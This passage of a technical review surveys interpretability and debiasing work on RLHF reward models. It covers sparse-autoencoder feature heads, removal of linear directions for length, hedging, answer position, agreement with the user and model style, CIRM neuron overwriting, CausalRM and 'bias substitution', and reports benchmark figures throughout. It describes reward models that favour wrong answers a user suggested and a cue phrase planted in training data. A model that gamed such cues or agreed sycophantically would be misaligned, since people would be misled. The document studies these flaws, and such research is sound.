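The preference data can explain some of these reactions. A commenter found 940 pairs in HH-RLHF's training set in which only the rejected answer contained "https://" and 199 in which only the chosen one did. In the regression on pairs, a cue with those counts would get a weight of −ln(940/199) = −1.55 if it were independent of everything else. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, which give a weight of only −0.33.

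Another commenter asked whether reading high-scoring answers and editing them would have revealed the same cues without an autoencoder. The study didn't test this. The researchers replied that features help to isolate an effect, because an edit meant to change one property often changes others, such as the final punctuation. Their autoencoders for later layers were also poor, even though they had trained them on the reward model itself, so a mismatch between the reward model and the original language model may not be the only cause of the problems there.

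### SARM: a head that reads features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the error term by making the features part of the reward model. They first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from halfway up a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above that point, froze the encoder and attached a linear head to its activations. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining layers on Skywork's collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The resulting model, SARM, computes its score as

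r = Σ f_i w_i,

where w_i is the weight the head gives to feature i. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The split into features is exact because the head sees nothing else.

The largest version of SARM has 4.3 billion parameters and scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six categories. The full-depth Skywork model, trained on the same collection, scored 71.8. Most of the lead comes from one category, Ties, where several answers are equally good and SARM scored 79.6 against 71.7. SARM scored lower on safety, 91.3 against 94.2. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help this design, but without a comparison to an ordinary linear head on the same half-depth network, it is unclear whether they help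 or hurt overall.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer that the reward head reads in a 3-billion-parameter backbone with 28 layers. Scores were 36.2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14, 64.2 at layer 21 and 62.9 at layer 28. Reading from layer 14 instead of the last layer therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the experiment didn't measure reliance on surface cues.

GPT-4o named the features from the texts that activated them most. Features named "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" have positive weights, while "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" have negative ones. Some example texts don't fit the feature's name well. One example for "ethical considerations" is a polite closing line that invites further questions. If the feature responds mainly to such closings, its positive weight raises the score for a surface cue.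 A sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

To test whether they could steer the model, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one benchmark and multiplied its weight in the head by a constant. On another benchmark, scores of safe answers to risky prompts rose, while scores of all other answers hardly moved. Multiplying the weight by k changes an answer's score by exactly (k − 1) f_i w_i, so the test shows that the feature is active mainly in safe answers, even on new data. It doesn't show what activates the feature, which could be respect for the user's safety or a standard opening for refusals.

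Training also changed the layers below the frozen encoder, so the same feature could respond to different texts before and after. Zhang and colleagues avoided outdated names by naming the features once training was finished. But they did not check whether the encoder, which learned to separate properties in the original hidden states, separates them equally well in the new ones.

### SparseRM: features as a choice of directions

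Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, froze the whole backbone and used public autoencoders. For each dataset, they selected 128 features that were active more often in chosen answers and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. They projected the last token's hidden state onto these 256 directions and trained a small nonlinear head on these projections. The best layers were 13 for Gemma 2 2B, 15 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Gemma 2 9B, although autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B were available at only three layers.

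The table shows what the choice of features contributed with Gemma 2 9B, in percent of pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections on selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections on random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Selecting directions improved accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random, but using the whole hidden state did at least as well. The information relevant to these tasks is therefore spread widely enough that a random sample of directions captures most of it. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new data. When they used each head to filter training pairs for a policy, the policy's results were 0.3 to 1.2 points better with SparseRM than with a head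 on the whole hidden state. These differences are small and may depend on the particular training run.

Liu and colleagues looked up public descriptions of the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA. They considered four relevant to judging whether a statement is correct: those described as concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking, and untrue remarks. The feature for concluding statements has no obvious connection to truth. The descriptions also apply to feature activations, which are zero for most texts, whereas SparseRM's head reads projections, which are almost never zero. A text with no joke still has some projection on the "joking" direction, and the head can use that value. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing a feature changes the score.

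### How far to trust a feature's name

A misleading feature label can keep an auditor from finding the cue they are looking for. Sun and colleagues found a layer-3 feature that GPT-4o-mini had automatically labeled "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". In every example shown, the feature was active on the double asterisks that mark bold text. An auditor who relied on the label might conclude that the reward model values clear summaries, when the feature detects formatting.

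Agreement between labelers is only limited evidence that a feature's label is correct. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and human annotators rated how relevant 500 random features were to safety, and gave identical ratings for more than 80% of them. But both saw only texts in which the feature was active, so they could agree that those texts concern safety even if the feature responds to something else the texts have in common.

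Shi and colleagues ran a more useful test, which checked whether features could predict which training pairs teach a model about safety. They trained an autoencoder on a 1-billion-parameter reward model's hidden states, taken three quarters of the way through its layers, and picked 32 safety features. They used these features to rank all the training pairs by the strength of their safety signal, reversed the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its chat score stayed at about 90. When they instead reversed the pairs with the largest score gaps, safety fell to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. The features therefore identify pairs that teach a model about safety, but the test doesn't show whether the original model's score depended on those features.

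Research on ordinary language models suggests that the coefficients used to select features may not predict the causal effects of many of those features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared these coefficients with the effect of steering the model along the selected directions. In four models, the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that a causal effect is useful evidence for a feature's name, because a name based only on example texts may be an artifact of the dataset.

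To test whether SARM's "ethical considerations" feature is named correctly, researchers could write some answers that discuss privacy but have no polite closing, and others that have the closing but no ethical content. If only the closing activates the feature, the name is wrong. They could then remove the feature and measure how much the score difference between answers with and without the closing shrinks. Removing the feature is easy in SARM because its contribution to the score is a single product. In an ordinary reward model, researchers would also have to check how much the reconstruction alone changes the score.

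## Length, hedging, position and agreement as directions in the hidden states

A researcher who suspects a particular cue can write pairs of answers that differ mainly in that cue, such as a direct and a hedged version of the same statement, and average the differences between their hidden states. This avoids searching thousands of autoencoder features for the cue. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with the final hidden state that the reward head reads. They measured how length, hedging, position and agreement with the user affect the score, and tried to remove each cue. They also measured whether scores depend on the style of particular language models.

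The experiments covered five public reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline but have different backbones: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is a Llama 3.1 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

Most of the test questions have known answers, so the researchers could change a cue while holding correctness fixed. The questions come from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks).

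### A direction from two averages

Let m⁺ be the average hidden state of the answers that have the cue and m⁻ the average of those that don't. The difference-of-means direction is

p = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖.

Marks and Tegmark used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) to study how language models represent true and false statements. It involves no training, and Fein and colleagues needed only about 500 questions from most datasets. To remove the direction, they apply a null-space projection, the same subtraction as in the removal test for probes but with an adjustable strength α:

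h_new = h − α(p·h)p.

A full removal has α = 1. With several directions, they first make them perpendicular to one another and then subtract each one.

Suppose direct answers have an average hidden state of (2, 1) and hedged answers (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is p = (0.6, 0.8). If the head vector is w = (1, −2) and the constant is zero, direct answers score 0 on average and hedged answers −5. For the direct average, p·h is 2, so full removal subtracts 2p = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the hedged average, p·h is 7, so it subtracts 7p = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves the same vector, which means both averages now score 2.

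The projection multiplies the average score gap by 1 − α. Setting α to 0.5 would leave a hedging penalty of 2.5 points, and setting it to 1.5 would turn the penalty into a bonus of 2.5 points. At α = 1, the average gap is guaranteed to disappear for any linear head on the examples that define the direction. The experiments have to test whether the correction carries over to new questions and what else it changes.

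*LEACE* (2023) proves that once two groups have the same average hidden state, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, though a nonlinear classifier still might.

With a linear head, editing the head vector has the same effect as editing every hidden state. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the head vector w with w − α(w·p)p for a direction p, and generalizes this to several directions. In the example, the edited head vector is (1.6, −1.2), which also scores both averages at 2.

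The edit can change comparisons unrelated to hedging. Suppose a correct direct answer has the hidden state (2, 0) and a wrong direct answer has (2, 1). The edit reduces the correct answer's lead from 2 points to 1.2, because part of the difference between the two hidden states lies along p.

### Length

For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

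| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before | Concise, after | Verbose correct solution, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% on verbose solutions comes from scoring longer solutions higher. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 25.0 points when the correct solution is long. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias to training data curated to discourage verbosity. Removing the length direction reduces the drops to between 3.0 and 6.4 points, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B is not statistically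 significant. Part of the penalty may be justified, since an 8-billion-parameter model can introduce errors when it nearly triples the length of a solution.

On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rise with answer length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may be better, or they may answer prompts that receive higher scores for other reasons. The GSM8K result therefore shows that these models undervalue long correct solutions to school math problems, not that they have a general bias against length.

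A direction built from long and short answers may also capture more than length. Liu and colleagues built one by contrasting the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good answers. In a separate set of answer pairs, the difference along this direction correlated only weakly with the difference in token count (0.20 on average). They conclude that the direction represents a broader style, including elaboration and confidence. But many of those pairs were deliberately matched for length, so there was little variation in length to correlate with. Fein and colleagues' pairs isolate length better because each long solution is a rewrite of the short one, but the rewriting prompt also asked for more explanation and context.

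### Hedging

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", each followed by the same answer. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

The models ranked hedged answers much too low. Their accuracy at scoring the correct answer above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Most models also scored wrong answers lower when they were hedged, but AllenAI-Llama-8B scored them higher 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

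After the removal, the accuracy penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The removal therefore transferred to new questions, but these had the same hedging sentence. As a broader test, the researchers took the 257 cases in RewardBench 2 where removing the direction changed which answer scored highest. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction therefore responds to other expressions of uncertainty too, though the difference is modest.

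Liu and colleagues found a related weakness in longer professional answers. Lawyers prepared good answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote some of them without the appropriate caveats. Eight reward models scored the answer with the caveats higher in 21% to 77% of pairs, with two models below 50%.

Fein and colleagues also report that removing the hedging direction makes the preference for directness depend on whether the reward model can identify the correct answer. They divided the MMLU questions by whether the model ranked the correct answer first when no answer was hedged. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct correct answer above its hedged version on 99.7% of the questions where it had ranked the correct answer first and 98.6% of the rest. After the removal, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%.

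Selection could produce part of this difference. A question enters the second group because its direct correct answer scored low, and sometimes the exact wording is the only reason for the low score. The hedged version is worded differently, so it avoids some of this effect and will tend to score higher. Grouping the questions by the score of a third wording of the correct answer, and then comparing the direct and hedged versions, would show how much of the pattern remains.

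### Stated confidence and the strength of the removal

A related test appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. In a well-calibrated reward model, the high-confidence version should score highest mostly on questions where the model also ranks the correct answer first. The table gives the correlation between these two outcomes at different strengths of removal.

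| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubles the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cuts it by more than half for both Llama-based models, where the direction apparently also carries information about whether the answer is right. At α = 1.5, the correlation is near zero for every model, probably because the removal overshoots and introduces a new preference unrelated to correctness. No single strength suits all five models, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose the strength.

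### Position

In the multiple-choice test, Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through positions A to D and measured accuracy at each. They report deviations of 2% to 28%, which roughly match the standard deviations of accuracy across the four positions. The largest standard deviation is 27.7 percentage points, for DeBERTa on GSM8K, and the smallest is 0.8, for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU.

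They also listed the options in a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. DeBERTa was 37.2 points more accurate on GSM8K when the correct option came last. The newer models were more accurate overall when it came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference was 24.3 points on GSM8K, but there was no gap on BigBench.

Removing the position directions (one per letter in the multiple-choice test) helped much less consistently than removing the hedging direction. It reduced DeBERTa's standard deviation on GSM8K from 27.7 to 4.3, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0, and left Skywork-Llama-8B's unchanged at about 7.6. In the sentence format, Skywork-Llama-8B's gap on GSM8K fell from 24.3 to 19.1. Much of the position effect remains in most of the newer models after removal, although Fein and colleagues class position with length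 and hedging as a simple bias that linear removal can correct.

### Agreement with the user

To study agreement, the researchers added a sentence to the user's message, "I think the answer is...", followed by a correct or incorrect option. They first considered only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest without any suggestion. If the model agrees with a wrong suggestion on one of these questions, its ranking has changed from correct to incorrect.

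All five models often agreed with the wrong suggestion. The rate was 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 63% for DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues found an agreement direction by contrasting answers that repeat the user's suggestion with answers that give another option. The next table shows the effect of removing this direction, in percent, as a simple average over the four datasets. Harmful agreement means following a wrong suggestion on a question the model had ranked correctly. Useful agreement means following a correct suggestion on a question it had ranked wrongly.

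| Reward model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Useful, before | Useful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 | 64.4 | 43.5 | 29.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 | 34.8 | 47.3 | 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 | 18.3 | 43.6 | 25.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 26.5 |

For every model, the removal reduces useful agreement more than harmful agreement. Useful agreement falls by 13 to 54 points, while harmful agreement falls by only 2 to 11, except for AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, where it rises from 75.6% to 88.7%. The useful rates all end up close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, so the models have lost most of the benefit of a correct hint.

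The final layer may be a poor place to separate agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built a difference-of-means direction for each kind of agreement at each layer of ordinary language models. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. Adding either direction in the middle layers mainly changed the matching kind of agreement.

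These models wrote their own answers to simple questions that they could answer without a suggestion. If reward models have similar middle layers, removing the direction for agreement with incorrect claims from those layers might reduce harmful agreement with fewer side effects. Fein and colleagues removed directions only at the final layer, so their result doesn't rule this out.

### The style of particular language models

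Fein and colleagues measured style by how probable an answer is under one language model compared with others. For model m, they divided the logarithm of the answer's probability by the answer's length in bytes, then subtracted the median of this value over the other models in a panel of ten. If the value is −0.40 under m and the median of the others is −0.55, the difference is +0.15, which means the answer is relatively typical of m. They then correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts.

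For each reward model, the correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in size. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores. The largest value was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

All five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, had their highest positive correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeBERTa had a stronger negative correlation, of −0.23, with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Skywork-Qwen-8B correlated less with Qwen3-8B (0.06) than with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (0.17). These style preferences therefore don't seem to be inherited from the backbone, unlike the preference for words such as "love" or "freedom". Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn the style of the language models that wrote much of the public preference data.

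The evidence for a style bias is weaker than the evidence for the other cues because this test doesn't hold quality fixed. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives relatively high probability to good answers, an unbiased reward model would show the same correlation. The calculation also mixes answers to different prompts. Comparing the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt would remove differences between prompts, and comparing answers of equal quality would test for a style bias.

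### How many directions a cue occupies

Fein and colleagues classed length, hedging and position as simple biases, which linear removal can correct, and agreement and model style as complex biases, which it can't. For evidence that doesn't depend on whether the removal succeeds, they used iterative null-space projection, which alternates between training a linear classifier and removing the direction it relies on. The method comes from *Null It Out* (2020), and Elazar and colleagues also used it on BERT.

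The table shows how well the first and second classifiers separate the two groups of answers, measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random example from one group a higher value than a random example from the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Each cell gives the range over the five reward models.

| Property | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
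| Length | 0.837 to 1.000 | 0.509 to 0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812 to 1.000 | 0.516 to 0.561 |
| Position | 0.642 to 0.935 | 0.511 to 0.539 |
| Harmful against useful agreement | 0.491 to 0.771 | 0.378 to 0.534 |
| Model style | 0.659 to 0.850 | 0.534 to 0.621 |

For length, hedging and position, one direction usually holds nearly everything a linear classifier can use. Removing it lowers the separability of length in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.996 to 0.509. The main exception is length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where separability falls only from 1.000 to 0.770. If a second classifier still works after the removal, that doesn't prove the cue needs several removals, because the first classifier may have found a poor direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference of means removed gender information from word vectors about as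 well as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

The test supports the two groups less clearly than Fein and colleagues suggest. Style is harder to detect at first than hedging, but removing one direction brings it close to chance in most models, as it does for the simple cues. The agreement row also differs from the others because it measures whether the hidden states distinguish harmful from useful agreement, while the direction the researchers removed separates agreement from disagreement. The low values help explain why removing agreement hurts both kinds, but they don't show that agreement itself occupies many directions.

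Some agreement values fall below chance, down to 0.378. Fein and colleagues consider this consistent with several redundant directions, but redundant information should keep a classifier above chance. Values this low more likely reflect small samples or dependence between the training and test examples, the problem that pushed one of Kirin's probes below 50%.

How separable a cue is also doesn't predict how well removing it works. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, one direction held almost all the linear information about position, but removing the position directions barely changed the multiple-choice results. After one removal for length, the same model still held considerable information about length, but its accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank from 11.8 points to 3.0. The score changes only through the part of the cue that lies along the head vector, while a classifier can pick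 up any trace of it.

### What removal does to general accuracy

On RewardBench 2, removing the length direction lowered average accuracy over the five models from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%, and removing length, position, hedging and stated confidence together gave 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the removals don't significantly degrade the models, using a test that allows a loss of up to 5 points. This margin is generous, since it is about as large as the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. The measured losses are much smaller. Among the newer models, the largest was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B after removing length.

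The scores can change much more than the ranking. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, although accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three. Fein and colleagues interpret smaller gaps as a sign that spurious correlations had inflated the scores. But three quarters of this model's average gap lay along the supposed hedging direction, so that direction probably overlaps with much of what the head uses to score quality. The rest of the hidden state contains enough of the same information to preserve the ranking.

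Scaling down the scores doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it does affect RLHF. *Reward Bias Substitution* explains that halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model. A developer who removes a direction may therefore need to rescale the scores before comparing the resulting policies.

### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so a correlation between length and score affects the selection only if it exists within a prompt. Suppose two answers to an essay prompt have 400 and 500 words and score 6 and 5, while two answers to a factual question have 20 and 40 words and score 2 and 1. The correlation between length and score is 0.92 across all four answers, but −1 within each prompt, because the shorter answer scores higher. Correcting the pooled correlation by lowering the scores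 of long answers would strengthen the existing preference for short ones. Part of a pooled correlation may also come from arbitrary score differences between prompts, which pairwise training does not remove.

Fein and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to generate 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. They built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts, then tested it on 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Another method, which corrects for length over the whole dataset, reduced the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but left the average size within a prompt at 0.12.

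For four of the five reward models, an automatic comparison that adjusts for length favored the answers selected after the removal, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the originals. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46.2%, significantly below half, even though its correlation had moved closer to zero, so reducing the influence of length on the score doesn't guarantee better answers.

On GSM8K, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their correlations between length and score were already 0.03 or smaller, so the removal had little to correct.

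These experiments show that a length direction carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but not that a direction built from mathematics problems would help with open-ended instructions, because Fein and colleagues built a separate direction for AlpacaEval. They acknowledge that results depend on the data used to build the direction, and that most of their tests use questions with checkable answers. For advice or essays, researchers would need another way to hold quality fixed, such as having experts confirm that two versions of an answer are equally good.

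## Removing surface cues and what optimization does next

Fein and colleagues used a projection that edits only the final hidden state. Earlier layers may already have mixed a cue such as length with information the head needs. One alternative is to overwrite activations inside a trained reward model. Another is to train the model to put such cues in a vector that the head doesn't read.

### Overwriting the units that follow a cue

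*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) addresses five cues that a program can count: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt. Its method, CIRM, runs 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and records the activation of every neuron, meaning each number in the output of an internal weight matrix, at the last token. For each cue, CIRM computes the rank correlation between each neuron's activation and the amount of the cue, then selects the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

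Any two answers then have the same values at the selected neurons, so a difference in length can affect the score only through neurons the method didn't select.

The researchers used the same 500 examples to choose k for each cue. They overwrote 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, but only 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX, a larger one built on Llama 3. The table compares CIRM with two corrections for length alone, by percent accuracy on RM-Bench. Style favors the better answer in Easy pairs and the worse one in Hard pairs.

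| Method | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | GRM, overall | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard | FsfairX, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Fitted length correction | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, but this seems to be mainly because it has little effect. It lowers accuracy on Easy pairs by at most half a point. On Hard pairs, it raises GRM's accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowers FsfairX's by 0.8. The fixed penalty raises accuracy on Hard pairs by 6 to 10 points and gives FsfairX its best overall accuracy. The fitted correction goes too far with FsfairX, which then does much better when style favors the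 wrong answer.

The researchers also used the scores to choose training pairs for two policies. In all four combinations of reward model and policy, the fixed penalty gave the highest length-adjusted win rates, while CIRM gave higher unadjusted win rates than the penalty. Longer answers can score higher on the unadjusted measure. With FsfairX, CIRM improved both measures by 1 to 2 points, but the chosen answer was still the longer one in about 63% of the training pairs, so a weaker preference for length can't explain the improvement.

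Most of the neurons that correlate strongly with a cue are in early layers, and Shinoda and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly encode these biases there. Overwriting the early and late neurons separately would test whether the early ones also affect the score more.

### Training the model to separate cues from causes

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes CausalRM, which, unlike CIRM, doesn't need a list of measurable cues. It turns the final hidden state h into two vectors. The first, z_c, has 128 entries and is meant to hold whatever causes people to prefer an answer. The second, z_n, has 512 entries and is meant to hold everything else, such as length. The reward head reads only z_c. During training, the model adds random noise to both vectors, which limits how much information they can carry.

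Training minimizes

L_pref + λ₁K_c + λ₂K_n + λ₃L_rec − λ₄L_adv.

- L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for scores computed from z_c.
- K_c and K_n penalize the two vectors for carrying information, by measuring how far their distributions depart from a standard normal distribution.
- L_rec is the squared error in rebuilding h from both vectors together, so information that z_c drops has to go into z_n.
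- L_adv is the Bradley-Terry loss of a second head, the adversary, which tries to predict preferences from z_n.

The adversary learns to minimize L_adv, while the backbone and the maps that produce the two vectors learn to maximize it. This should leave z_n with no information that predicts preference.

The finished model scores answers without the noise, so the two linear steps, from h to z_c and from z_c to the score, amount to a single linear head. Any benefit must therefore come from how training shaped the backbone and the weights of these two steps.

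On pairs of mathematical solutions, CausalRM reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. To test whether length affected the scores, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of 0.03, while the other reward models' averages varied much more and tended to fall for longer solutions. The 0.03 figure is hard to interpret without knowing the overall spread of each model's scores.

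In a second test, the researchers planted a cue by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test pairs, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer, so it no longer indicated which was better. The standard model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained and tested on unaltered data (59.2% versus 70.6%), while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower (70.6% versus 72.3%). On other datasets, the average loss was 5.8 points for the standard model and 1.1 for CausalRM.

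If the phrase was added independently to each answer, only the chosen answer has it in 64% of training pairs and only the rejected one in 4%. The optimal weight on the phrase in the pairwise regression is then ln(0.64/0.04) = 2.77, twice the weight on quality in the earlier worked example. In the test, exactly one answer has the phrase in 42% of pairs. A model that always picked that answer, and was right 70.6% of the time on the other pairs, would score about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, so it probably picked the answer with the phrase in nearly all of those pairs.

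### What decides which information is causal

CausalRM's objective doesn't guarantee a correct separation, because it sorts information by how well that information predicts the labels. In the altered data, the planted phrase predicts them very well. L_pref therefore rewards keeping the phrase in z_c, and the adversary pushes it out of z_n, so both terms should move it into the vector the head reads.

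CausalRM's information penalty may explain part of its robustness. InfoRM, a competing method that relies on such a penalty without the second vector or the adversary, lost 4.0 points. But whether a phrase is present takes very little information to represent, so it isn't clear why a penalty would remove it.

Preference data alone can't show whether judges like answers that open politely, or whether they don't care and the better answers in the dataset happen to open that way. Both cases can produce the same preference pairs, and a method that uses only those pairs will learn the same reward model. Telling the cases apart requires further evidence, such as judgments of answers that differ only in their opening.

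InfoRM also shows that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs may be a poor predictor of how well the policy performs. On mathematical solutions, its accuracy was 66.1%, less than 2 points below the standard model's. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the standard model solved 67.8% of problems, but the one trained with InfoRM solved 48.0%, down from 66.9% before training. Yang and colleagues found that the InfoRM policy often left solutions unfinished, without a final answer in the required format.

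### Correcting one cue can change another

In RLHF, a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting model, π_ref. With ideal training, the policy becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

*Reward Bias Substitution* uses this formula to work out what happens when a developer removes one cue from the reward. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and that these are normally distributed across the starting model's answers. Training then shifts the average of each property by its total covariance with the three terms in the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward takes away one covariance, so

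change in confidence = −Cov(confidence, length)/β,
change in quality = −Cov(quality, length)/β.

If the starting model's longer answers are usually more hedged, the first covariance is negative and the policy becomes more confident. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had been keeping confidence lower. The paper calls such a side effect "bias substitution" if quality doesn't improve. Its full classification compares the policies trained with and without the correction.

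| True quality | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

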